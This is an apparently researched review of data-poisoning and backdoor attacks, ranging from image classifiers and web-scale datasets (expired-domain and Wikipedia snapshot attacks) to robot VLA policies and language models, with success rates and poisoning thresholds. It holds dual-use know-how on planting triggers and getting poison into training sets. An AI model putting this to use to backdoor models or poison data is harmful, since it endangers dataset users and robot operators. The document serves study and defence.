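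| Attack | Last layer only, network known | Last layer only, network unknown | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 9% | 2% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 10% | 3% |

On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, bullseye polytope did much better against models trained from scratch, with a success rate of 44%, and gradient matching reached 32%. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many published methods posed no practical threat but some recent ones were cause for concern.

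The results are strong evidence against the early success rates, which depended on setups a real victim would be unlikely to use. They are weaker evidence about what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers mostly ran each attack as published, without adapting it to the new conditions. Adaptation can restore much of an attack's success, as it did when gradient matching took augmentation into account. On the same benchmark, Geiping and colleagues raised their average success rate from 30% to 41% by computing the poisons against six models of three designs instead of one model. Most of the gain came from the VGG11 design, on which success rose from 8% to 35%.

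### Newer tests

Han and colleagues followed the benchmark's protocol in 2026, with 20 trials per setting and 500 poisons on CIFAR-10. With no defence, feature collision succeeded in 15 to 35% of trials, bullseye polytope in 95 to 100%, and gradient matching in 75 to 100%, depending on ε. The later attacks therefore still succeed far more often than the early ones. The figures for gradient matching are much higher than in 2021, probably in part because the attacker now knew the victim's design. The 2021 figure was an average over three victims, two of which had different designs from the one the attacker had used.

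Clean-label backdoors have improved more. Han and colleagues also tested two newer methods. Narcissus optimises the trigger without any knowledge of the victim's training set, and Wicked Oddities selects the images that are most useful to poison. With 1% of the training set poisoned and every label correct, these attacks succeeded on 90 to 94% of triggered images against models trained from scratch, compared with 1 to 3% in the 2021 benchmark. The newer methods kept their own triggers and settings, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the low scores of 2021 no longer describe what clean-label backdoors can do.

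Success rates can also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on 100 photographs of planes, with each of the nine other classes as the false label and eight trials per combination. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack always worked in 59% of the combinations and worked less than 40% of the time in 17% of them.

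The researchers could partly predict which target images would be hard to poison by training 100 models on clean data and recording how often each test image was labeled correctly over the course of training. Images that the models classified correctly early and consistently were harder to poison. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified images and 94% of the time on the 50 least consistent. For dogs, nearly every attack worked at a 1% poisoning rate, so the difference almost disappeared, but at 0.1% the attack succeeded 26% of the time on consistent images and 66% on inconsistent ones. The pattern didn't hold on TinyImageNet, which the researchers attributed to its having only 500 training images per class.

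Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets. That is reasonable if the attacker needs one particular image misclassified. An attacker who can choose among many targets will pick an easy one, so the higher figure is more relevant in that case. Xu and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knows the clean training data, the model's design and the training procedure. In 2021, bullseye polytope succeeded only around 10% of the time against a network unknown to the attacker. Neither newer study repeats those tests, so that result stands for now. Comparisons across the wider literature also remain difficult, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still calls for shared datasets and measures.

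### Poisoning one's own pictures

Some people use the same techniques to protect themselves from face recognition systems, which companies may train on photographs posted online. Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey slightly alter a person's photographs before they are posted, so that a system trained on them will fail to recognise that person in later, unaltered photographs. In one experiment in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), changing each colour value in the protected people's photographs by at most 8 cut a model's accuracy on those people to 8%.

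Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that tools such as Fawkes and LowKey give a false sense of security. The user alters a picture once, before posting it, but a company may keep its copy for years. The alteration therefore has to fool every model that anyone later trains on that copy, including models that use techniques invented after the picture was posted. After testing both tools, they report that a company can defeat the protection without knowing about it, by waiting for better vision models and training again on the old pictures. Users can't strengthen the alteration in pictures the company has already copied.

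This objection is more serious for private individuals than for ordinary attackers, because the poison has to work in every deployed system to keep someone unrecognised, but in only one to get an attacker's bag past a scanner.

Artists have a similar complaint about text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts and learn from captioned images on the web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gave them a way to make such copying harm the model. An individual can do this even though the models train on hundreds of millions of images or more, because the poison only has to outweigh the clean pictures of one subject and closely related subjects. Any one subject appears in few of the training images. In a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, the researchers found that over 92% of subjects each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the images.

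Shan and colleagues first tried pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This attack needed 500 to 1,000 poisoned pairs, which were easy to filter out. Nightshade changes the pixels instead. A person still sees a picture that matches its caption, but the features a model extracts from it shift towards another subject, much as in feature collision. Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 such pictures could control what Stable Diffusion XL, a leading model at the time, produced for a chosen word. With 50, the model was likely to draw a cow when the prompt mentioned a car. The damage spread to related prompts, so poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon". After separate attacks on 250 prompts, the model could no longer produce meaningful images.

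Like a photograph of a face, an artist's altered picture is fixed once it is published, so a developer could in principle wait for a model or filter that removes the effect. Shan and colleagues report that Nightshade resists a range of existing defences, but their tests cannot rule out that a later one will work. They propose the tool as a deterrent to developers who ignore requests not to collect an artist's work, which is a more modest aim than lasting protection. It may achieve that aim if cleaning the pictures costs more than leaving them out.

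## How poisoned data could enter real datasets

Nightshade works only if a developer copies the altered pictures into a training set. Other attacks depend on the same step, and most papers on poisoning assume that the attacker has managed it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could do this. They found two ways to get poisoned data into datasets collected from the web. Robot datasets are built differently, so an attacker would mostly need other routes.

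### Web addresses that change hands

The largest collections of captioned images are distributed as lists of web addresses, without the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy rules also discourage maintainers from handing out copies. Anyone who wants to train on the collection runs a program that visits each address and saves whatever it finds there.

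The content at a listed web address may have changed since the maintainers made the list. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what every address under it returns. Criminals already buy lapsed domains to spread malware or take over old email accounts. The attacker doesn't need to know when a victim will download the data, since the new content stays in place for as long as the attacker keeps the domain. However, the attacker can't change the captions or add or remove entries, because the captions and entries are part of the published list.

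In 2022 the researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres failed in both May and August, and then checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. This is what they found for five of the ten, with the approximate number of images worked out from the percentages:

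| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Minimum share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% (190 images) |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% (2,600) |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% (200,000) |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% (750,000) |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% (230,000) |

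The paper's best-known estimate is that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M by buying domains for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. New datasets were vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that an attacker could already control 0.1% of it for $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting web addresses and some of the early domains had lapsed by then.

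An attacker who buys a dataset's expired domains can poison only copies downloaded afterward, so Carlini and colleagues measured how often people still download old datasets. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images, and logged the requests for a year. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and made at least half its requests for that dataset's images. Even by this strict test, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, including at least ten a month for LAION-400M and at least 29 a month for Conceptual Captions 3M.

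The researchers then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They looked for images whose captions already described the false class they wanted, on domains that would cost $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of those images. A model trained on the result assigned the false class to the target image in 60% of attempts. Attacks intended to make an image filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe for work succeeded more than 90% of the time. Carlini and Terzis had written their own captions in the earlier attacks on models like CLIP, so this test with existing captions removed an important doubt about whether an outsider could do the same.

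The $60 buys the 40,000 cheapest images, whatever their captions, so most of them would be useless to an attacker who needs captions about one subject. But the simulated attack used only 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. I read the $60 as evidence that access is cheap, and the simulation as the better guide to what an attacker with a specific target would spend.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had poisoned a dataset this way. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M they found only one, and its new owner answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M more than 170 million images had changed in some way, but none of the few thousand domains they sampled looked malicious.

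### What the maintainers did

The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, now come with a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. The researchers also added an option to check these hashes to the most popular download program. Turning it on protects people who download LAION-400M from the $60 attack.

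Users who don't check downloaded images against cryptographic hashes of the originals are still vulnerable to swapped images. Some may skip the check because it also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes or recompresses a picture. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file exactly, so a user who enforced the check would have to discard most of the images still available. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes but can be fooled by an attacker. Two of the older face datasets already had cryptographic hashes, but nearly all the download programs ignored them.

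A later version of the paper covers three large datasets that came out after its findings were first published, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC. None of them had the recommended hashes, and $1,000 would buy at least 0.01% of the images in each.

### Edits timed before a snapshot

The other attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, targets datasets that developers build from snapshots, the copies of a site's content that its operator publishes at regular intervals. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and offers snapshots instead. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment would rarely end up in a snapshot. But Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, and the researchers could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. If an attacker edited the article shortly before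 then, the snapshot would permanently include the edit, even if volunteers undid it soon afterwards.

The researchers tested the idea by studying 18 months of past edits, without editing anything. About a third of the corrections had taken more than an hour. They estimated from this that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They don't expect anyone to reach such figures, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals, but an attacker would need to poison only a tiny fraction of that many articles. They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include trusted moderators' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind the site, acknowledged the weakness.

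Frontrunning is mainly a problem for language models. It could also affect vision models, because some of the image lists contain many pictures from Wikipedia articles. The researchers didn't measure how many of those pictures an attacker could replace in time.

### How robot demonstrations reach a training set

Web crawlers can collect millions of captioned pictures, but ordinary web pages don't contain the arm movements that a robot policy learns from. Someone has to record those on a robot, so an attacker has to either supply recordings or tamper with the ones other people supply.

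*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) describes an open repository of more than a million recorded runs from 22 types of robot, built by a collaboration of 21 institutions. To poison it, an outsider would presumably have to join or break into one of the contributing groups, or be accepted as a new one. That is harder than buying a domain, although the project hopes to broaden participation.

LeRobot is open to far more people. It is an open-source robotics project at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets on a site called the Hub. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025), a post that invites contributions, describes the team's efforts to make recording possible "at home, at school, or anywhere" by cutting the cost of hardware and simplifying uploads. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, a single command records a set of demonstrations and uploads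 it. Someone who contributes this way chooses the scene, the written instruction and the recorded actions, while the buyer of an expired domain chooses only the picture.

An uploaded dataset enters a model only if a developer selects it for training. SmolVLA, a small VLA, is a well-documented example. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) trained it entirely on community recordings before adapting it to particular tasks. They chose 481 datasets from the Hub, with 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million camera frames, filtering them by robot type, number of episodes, general quality and frame coverage.

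Many contributors had left the task description empty or written something like "Hold" or "task desc", so Shukor and colleagues had another model write a short new instruction from sample frames and the original text. Camera names were also unreliable. "Laptop" meant a view from above in one dataset and a view from the robot's wrist in another, so the researchers corrected the names by hand.

Rewriting the instruction would probably remove an odd trigger word, and a person sorting camera views might notice something strange in the picture. But these checks are meant to catch careless recordings, and a careful attacker's recordings would be steady, complete and well labelled. The filters that Shukor and colleagues list would not exclude episodes in which a mug sits on the table and the arm does something slightly different, because that is not a quality fault.

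Later cleaning has had a similar focus. Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* contains 791 datasets and 50,622 episodes from 235 contributors. Its makers started with 851 datasets and describe in detail the faults they dealt with: missing video files, incompatible data types, differing numbers of cameras and timestamps that didn't line up. These faults make training crash or visibly misbehave, which a successful poison would not do. Watching the videos one by one is not a long-term solution either. *Scizor* (2025), which proposes an automatic way to select good robot data, describes manual annotation as infeasible for large datasets.

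Robot datasets are also small enough that a single contributor can supply a noticeable share of the data. Hugging Face's *Community Dataset v1*, a selection used to train SmolVLA, has 11,132 episodes from 55 people or groups. Each supplied about 200 episodes on average, or 1.8% of the total, which is 180 times the share in the $60 estimate for LAION-400M. In the larger third collection, the most active contributor supplied 57 of the 791 datasets. These contributors are presumably enthusiasts with no bad intentions, but in a collection of this size, a patient attacker with a cheap robot arm could reach poisoning rates that would be infeasible for someone adding pictures to a web-scale dataset.

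### Does central hosting solve the problem?

LeRobot users download recordings directly from the Hub, so a stranger with $60 can't poison the data by buying lapsed domains. But the owner of a Hub repository can upload new files, so the data can still change between one person's inspection and another person's download.

A user's exposure depends on how they request the data. LeRobot's training software loads a dataset by its repository name, and can stream the files from the Hub during training without saving a copy. The user can request a particular revision, which is a fixed earlier state of the repository. If they don't, the loader that Stanford BEHAVIOR's *lerobot dataset* adapted from LeRobot's code defaults to a label for the software version. That label identifies the format the program should expect, but doesn't guarantee that the videos are unchanged since someone last checked them.

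Repositories do change. In late August 2026, Hugging Face listed the third community collection as updated 21 days earlier. Such an update may only correct a file, but a user who identifies the collection only by name would get the new version without noticing.

The community collections copy many people's recordings into one repository that the project controls, so a contributor who later alters the original doesn't change the copy. To poison the collection, the contributor would have to tamper with the recordings before the project copied them. Someone who trains directly on an individual's repository has no such protection. The quick-start example in Hugging Face's *VLAb*, a kit for reproducing SmolVLA's training, does this with two individual datasets.

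The same kit shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards what a model was trained on. It points users to two collections, described as "almost exact datasets", that together hold 468 datasets and about 17,400 episodes, compared with 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes in the SmolVLA paper. The paper lists its datasets by name, but an investigator who suspected poisoning would need the exact files, and the names aren't enough to recover those if the owners have changed them since.

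The attacks on web data may also reach robots indirectly. SmolVLA's developers started from a vision-language model trained on images and text, and other VLAs start the same way. If someone had poisoned the web images used to train such a model, the robot's developer would inherit the effects without downloading any of those images. A backdoor might not work after the model is trained on robot actions, since Carlini and Terzis's backdoors could fail after much lighter adaptation.

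### Contractors, fleets and synthetic data

Companies also pay people to label images and record demonstrations. A dishonest labeller can assign wrong labels, but a dishonest robot operator has more control over the data because they move the objects and the arm. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, raise the possibility that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply data for adapting language models, but note that the feasibility of doing so is "less well studied". A company knows who its contractors are and has contracts with them, and it can give the same images to several labellers and compare their answers. That comparison is less useful for demonstrations, since two honest operators will rarely move an arm in the same way.

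A company whose robots or cars are already in use can train on what they record. An outsider can put an object in front of the camera, but the company decides which action counts as correct, much as the victims in Nelson and colleagues' spam experiments labelled the attacker's messages themselves. If the company trained on whatever its robots had done, without review, an attacker who tricked a robot into a wrong movement would supply both the picture and the action. A customer who operates the robot, and whose corrections go back to the manufacturer, would have even more influence over the training data.

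Synthetic data comes from simulators or other models rather than from outside contributors. The LeRobot team describes robot training data as a pyramid, with web data at the base, synthetic data in the middle and real recordings at the top. An attacker could try to poison synthetic data through the tools that produce it, such as a shared library of 3D objects or a downloaded image generator. SmolVLA relied on such a tool in a small way, because a model rewrote the instructions in its training data. If that model had contained a backdoor, a mark in the camera frames could have caused it to attach a false instruction to a genuine recording. There is no reason to think it did, but a developer who checks only the human contributors would overlook the possibility.

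### A share of the data or a fixed number of examples?

How much these routes matter depends on how much data an attacker must poison. If the attack requires a fixed percentage of the dataset, larger datasets are safer because the attacker has to poison more examples. But if a fixed number of examples is enough, a larger dataset offers no extra protection and gives the attacker more places to insert poisoned examples.

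Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this with language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean text. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and extra runs in which the smaller models got half or twice the usual amount of text.

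The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced nonsense. The researchers measured how much less predictable the text became after the trigger. On their scale, a rise of 50 means noticeable damage, and the rise exceeded 200 in all cases. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1%, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

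Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach because almost any random output counts as a success, so Souly and colleagues tried two other behaviours on a smaller scale. They continued training a partly trained model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned two finished chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples predicted success much better than their share of the training data did. For one of the chat models, this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

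The experiment did not demonstrate an attack on a deployed product. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They also didn't establish whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned examples.

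The evidence for images is partly similar. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share, though a small number had less effect in large datasets. A trigger phrase is also identical every time it appears, but a real sticker's appearance on camera varies. The simulated attack on LAION-400M used 1,000 images to change the classification of one picture, while the earlier experiment on 3 million images used three pairs. This comparison doesn't establish how the number needed grows with dataset size, because the researchers don't report trying fewer than 1,000 images and had to use existing captions. But it doesn't support the idea that 250 images would be enough for a dataset the size of LAION-400M.

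Training schedules complicate the comparison as well. Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect of poisoned data depends on how many separate updates to the model include some of it. The model in the LAION-400M simulation trained on every poisoned image 32 times, so a count of those images isn't equivalent to a count of documents that a model trains on once.

For robots, it isn't clear whether to count poisoned episodes or frames. An average SmolVLA episode has more than 450 frames, each with its own recorded action, and those frames resemble one another far more than 450 separate documents would. The robot also has to sustain the wrong behaviour over many movements while the scene changes in response. If an attack needed 250 poisoned episodes, they would make up about 1.1% of SmolVLA's training set, only slightly more than the average contributor supplied to the first community collection.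 In a dataset of a million episodes, they would make up 0.025%.

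## Poisoned demonstrations and what they teach a robot

A handful of poisoned episodes may be enough to compromise a robot trained on a small dataset. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) disabled a real robot arm on command after adding three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones. They conclude that the threat is practical, needs few resources and is hard to notice. Whether the result carries over to other robots depends partly on how a policy turns demonstrations into movement.

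### How a policy differs from a classifier

A classifier picks a class from a fixed list, while a policy outputs numbers on a continuous scale. For many robot arms, the action at time t is

a_t = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δr_x, Δr_y, Δr_z, g).

The first three numbers move the hand, the next three rotate it, and g opens or closes the gripper. Other policies output an angle for each joint.

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, point out that a robot can usually complete a task along many paths, so there is no single correct action at each moment of a demonstration. The label "speed limit" on a stop sign is plainly wrong, but if a robot's arm swings a few centimetres to the left, that may only reflect an operator's habit.

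It is also less clear what counts as a successful attack. The attacker may want the robot to fail, to make one particular movement, or to complete a different task. Failure is the easiest of these to cause but the hardest to attribute to the attack, because robots often fail without one.

A robot's errors also carry over from one step to the next. In the simulated tasks used by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DropVLA*, a run could last 220 steps, so even tiny errors have time to add up. The camera also gives the policy a chance to correct them. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let e_t be the distance between the hand and where it should be, d the error that each new action adds, and k the share of the existing error that the policy corrects at each step. Then

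e_{t+1} = (1 − k) · e_t + d.

If each step adds half a millimetre of error in the same direction and the policy corrects none of it, the hand is 110 mm off course after 220 steps, enough to miss a cup. If the policy corrects a tenth of the accumulated error at each step, the error levels off at 5 mm. An attacker therefore has to push the arm off course faster than the policy corrects it, teach the policy not to correct the error, or cause the error while the policy has no new image to work from.

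The last option exists because many policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes in order. The policy in the DropVLA experiments predicted eight actions at a time. If the robot executes all eight before the policy receives another image, only the first is based on a current image, and k is effectively zero for the rest.

A VLA receives camera images, an instruction and, usually, the current position of the arm's joints, and researchers have put triggers in all three.

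### Three poisoned episodes

Bühler and Schutera used an SO-101, a low-cost arm popular with hobbyists, and SmolVLA, the small VLA trained on community recordings. The arm had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random position and place it on a black square. An operator recorded 400 demonstrations of 15 seconds each, and the researchers kept 80 for testing.

In each poisoned episode, the instruction began with the trigger word "!Imperio", a curse from the Harry Potter books, and the recorded action was the same arm position at every moment. The researchers trained SmolVLA on the 320 clean episodes for 100,000 steps. They then trained three copies for another 40,000 steps, one on clean episodes only, one with a single poisoned episode added (a poisoning rate of 1/321, or 0.31%), and one with three added (3/323, or 0.93%). The attack is data-only, meaning that it changes nothing in the training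 program.

Each of the three models then controlled the real arm in 120 trials. The instruction was ordinary in 30 of them and contained the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end in the other 90. A trial counted as a success if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

| Poisoned episodes | Success with an ordinary instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
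| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

The two poisoned models failed in different ways. The researchers compared each model's predicted joint angles with the recorded ones in the 80 test episodes, and scaled the match from 0, the worst result in any condition, to 1, the best. All three models scored about 0.94 on ordinary instructions. The model trained with one poisoned episode still scored 0.94 when the trigger word was present, so the arm moved in roughly the right direction, but it rarely finished the task. With three poisoned episodes, the score fell to 0.17 and the arm locked into the position the attacker had chosen.

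The trigger word came first in every poisoned instruction, but the robot also failed every time the word came later. The match with the clean recordings was 0.05 with the word at the beginning, 0.18 in the middle and 0.27 at the end, so the learned behaviour was somewhat weaker when the word was in a position not used in the poisoned instructions.

Three episodes are very few, but several things made the backdoor easy to learn. No clean episode contained the word, so nothing in the data counteracted the backdoor. Each poisoned episode supplied many frames with the same false action. A fixed position is also about the simplest behaviour a policy can learn, similar in its simplicity to the random gibberish that Souly and colleagues trained their language models to produce.

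### What the experiment leaves open

Zero successes in 90 trials does not prove that the triggered robot never succeeds. If its true success rate were q, the chance of seeing no success in 90 independent trials would be

(1 − q)^90.

This chance falls to 5% when q is 3.3%, so a true success rate of up to about 3% would still fit the result. This uncertainty is small but covers only this one trained model. The researchers trained a single model for each number of poisoned episodes, and their error margins describe variation between three wordings of the instruction. Another training run, or three other poisoned episodes, might give a different result.

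The clean results are less precise because they come from only 30 trials per model. With 15 successes in 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. The experiment rules out a collapse in clean performance, but a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed.

The result for one poisoned episode needs the most caution. Bühler and Schutera compare the 6.7% with the 50% on ordinary instructions, a fall of about 43 percentage points. But the word also reduced the unpoisoned model's success to 27.8%, so about half of the fall occurs without any poison. They acknowledge this and suggest that the model may not handle unfamiliar instructions well. The remaining gap, 25 successes in 90 compared with 6 in 90, is too large to be explained by chance in the trials, though it could partly reflect differences between training runs. The evidence is much stronger with three poisoned episodes, because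 an unfamiliar word alone would not explain why the robot moved to the exact position the attacker had chosen.

The experiment covered one task, one arm, one trigger word and one unwanted behaviour, in front of a plain white background. It also favoured the attacker by putting the poisoned data in the last stage of training. Someone who downloads a model trained on poisoned community data and then trains it on their own clean recordings reverses that order, and Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor in language models.

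Bühler and Schutera also call it an open question whether the effect would hold on a dataset as large as the 22,900 episodes used to train SmolVLA. At that size, their 1% would be about 230 poisoned episodes. Because their experiment always used 320 clean episodes, it cannot show whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned episodes or their number. An attacker would need the 230 if it depends on the share, but three might still be enough if it depends on the number.

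The poisoned episodes were also crude. Each showed one still image throughout, paired with an action that never changed and an instruction that began with a strange word. Anyone who watched an episode would notice something was wrong, and rewriting the instructions, as SmolVLA's developers did, would probably remove the strange word.

The attacker must also get the trigger word to the robot. Someone who gives the robot its instructions would gain little from a backdoor, because they could order it to do something else, although a failure caused by the backdoor might look like an ordinary fault. The trigger is more useful to an attacker who controls only part of the instruction, for example if a company's software builds instructions from customers' orders, or if a robot takes voice commands from anyone in the room. An attacker could also choose a common word and wait for an ordinary user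 to say it. But a common word would probably appear in clean episodes, which would weaken the association, and the owner might come across the backdoor during testing.

### Dropping an object at a chosen moment

A robot that works normally and then drops what it is carrying could do more damage than one that freezes at the start of a task. Xu, Li and colleagues built DropVLA to make a robot open its gripper when a trigger appears. In this data-only attack, the attacker can alter a small share of the fine-tuning episodes, adding the trigger and changing the recorded gripper action, but cannot see or change the model or the training program.

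The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA, a widely used open VLA with 7 billion parameters, on 432 episodes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for robot arms. The trigger was a red circle in the top left corner of the camera image, the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction, or both. During testing, they switched on the trigger when the robot had lifted an object to a certain height. An attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 simulated seconds.

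| Episodes poisoned | Circle only | Word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% | 98.2% |

The lowest rate is about one episode in 432. The poisoned models still completed at least 95% as many ordinary tasks as the unpoisoned one.

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and when the trigger was the word alone, the runs differed widely. The reported spread at 1.25% is consistent with two runs succeeding nearly 100% of the time and one almost never. The spread at 0.31% is consistent with one run that worked and two that failed. With little poison, whether the model learned the word apparently depended largely on chance. This is a reason for caution about Bühler and Schutera's result for one poisoned episode, which came from a single training run with a word as the trigger.

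Changing the circle's shape, doubling its size or making it mostly transparent had no effect on the success rate, but moving it to the centre of the image cut the rate from 99.5% to 0.5% for the model trained with the circle alone. Liu and colleagues had similar trouble with fixed patches and object detectors. The drop also suggests that some of the victim's training choices helped the attacker. Xu, Li and colleagues turned off the usual image augmentation, which might otherwise have shifted the circle around during training. They also gave false labels to eight consecutive steps, the same length as the victim's action chunks, although they assume the attacker does not know the training settings.

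When the researchers tried the attack on a real seven-joint Franka arm, they used a blue cube on the table as the trigger and poisoned 4% of the episodes. The attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. This test also used a different policy, π0-fast, but the researchers think much of the drop in success occurred because the cube's position in the image shifts as the arm and camera move.

Where the backdoor worked, it carried over to other tasks. Models trained on one group of LIBERO tasks dropped objects in 96% of valid trials on another group when the circle was present, compared with 0.7% for the word. Opening the gripper is the same action whatever the robot is carrying, so the attacker does not need a poisoned episode for every task.

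### Small drifts within a chunk

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, make use of the moments when the policy has no new image. If each action moves the hand relative to its last position, small changes to the actions in a chunk add up. After K actions, the hand is at

p_{t+K} = p_t + (Δp_1 + δ_1) + … + (Δp_K + δ_K),

where Δp_i is the correct movement and δ_i the small change the backdoor adds to it. With eight actions and 2 mm of drift in each, the hand ends up 16 mm off course before the policy sees another image. The attack alters only the phase in which the arm approaches an object, when a small error can make it miss its grip. The researchers shape the drift so that it begins and ends smoothly, because a sudden jerk could reveal the tampering.

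The researchers report an attack success rate of 93.2% on LIBERO with under 2% of the data poisoned. The poisoned models completed 95.3% of ordinary tasks. The attack appears to require changing only the training data, since it works by altering demonstrations and the researchers call it black-box.

The attack succeeded less often on the more complex tasks, where, according to *SilentDrift*, the robot's paths vary more and it has more chances to recover. That fits the simple model above, in which the robot can start correcting again once a chunk ends and the camera shows the arm in the wrong place.

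The poisoned demonstrations in this attack are the closest equivalent to clean-label images. The researchers describe them as visually indistinguishable from successful runs. In the other attacks, someone who compared the instruction, video and recorded actions could in principle find a contradiction, such as a gripper that is closed in the video but open in the data.

### Making the robot do a different task

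Making a robot complete a task of the attacker's choosing is much harder than making it drop something. The poisoned demonstrations have to teach the robot to find an object, grasp it, carry it and put it down, correcting its movements along the way.

Zhou and colleagues tried to do this with a physical object as the trigger, although both the object and the robot were simulated. When a box with a toxic warning label is on the table, the attacker wants the robot to ignore its instruction, pick up the box and put it on the right side. The attacker contributes demonstrations of this behavior but has no knowledge of the model or control over training. This makes it a data-only attack, unlike the earlier BadVLA, which needs control of training. The demonstrations were recordings of people steering the simulated arm, and the instructions were the same as in the clean data.

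With 10% of the episodes poisoned, a VLA called π0 moved the box to the chosen place in 97.0% of trials on average, while OpenVLA did so in 58.4%. Both failed the user's task almost every time the box was there. In most of OpenVLA's remaining trials, the robot tried and failed to pick up the box or put it in the wrong place. When there was no box, both models did about as well as unpoisoned ones.

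The researchers also tried smaller amounts of poison. In this test the attack reached its goal in 84.9% of trials at a 10% poisoning rate, 66.5% at 2% and 22.9% at 1%. At 2% every task had one poisoned demonstration, but at 1% only half the tasks did, and the backdoor worked only in those. The skill of fetching the box did not carry over to other tasks, unlike the command to open the gripper. An attacker who wants to affect many tasks may therefore have to contribute poisoned demonstrations for each one. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a similar kind of backdoor with 1% poisoning, where recordings from five different tasks replaced five of 500 LIBERO demonstrations.

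The attack's success depended heavily on how easy the trigger object was to grasp. When the trigger was a knife, which even the human operators found hard to pick up, the robot reached for it in most trials but completed the attacker's task in only 25.6%. The object's size made little difference as long as it was the same in training and testing, but a backdoor trained with one size mostly failed when the object was a different size. This could weaken the attack outside the simulator, where apparent size changes with distance.

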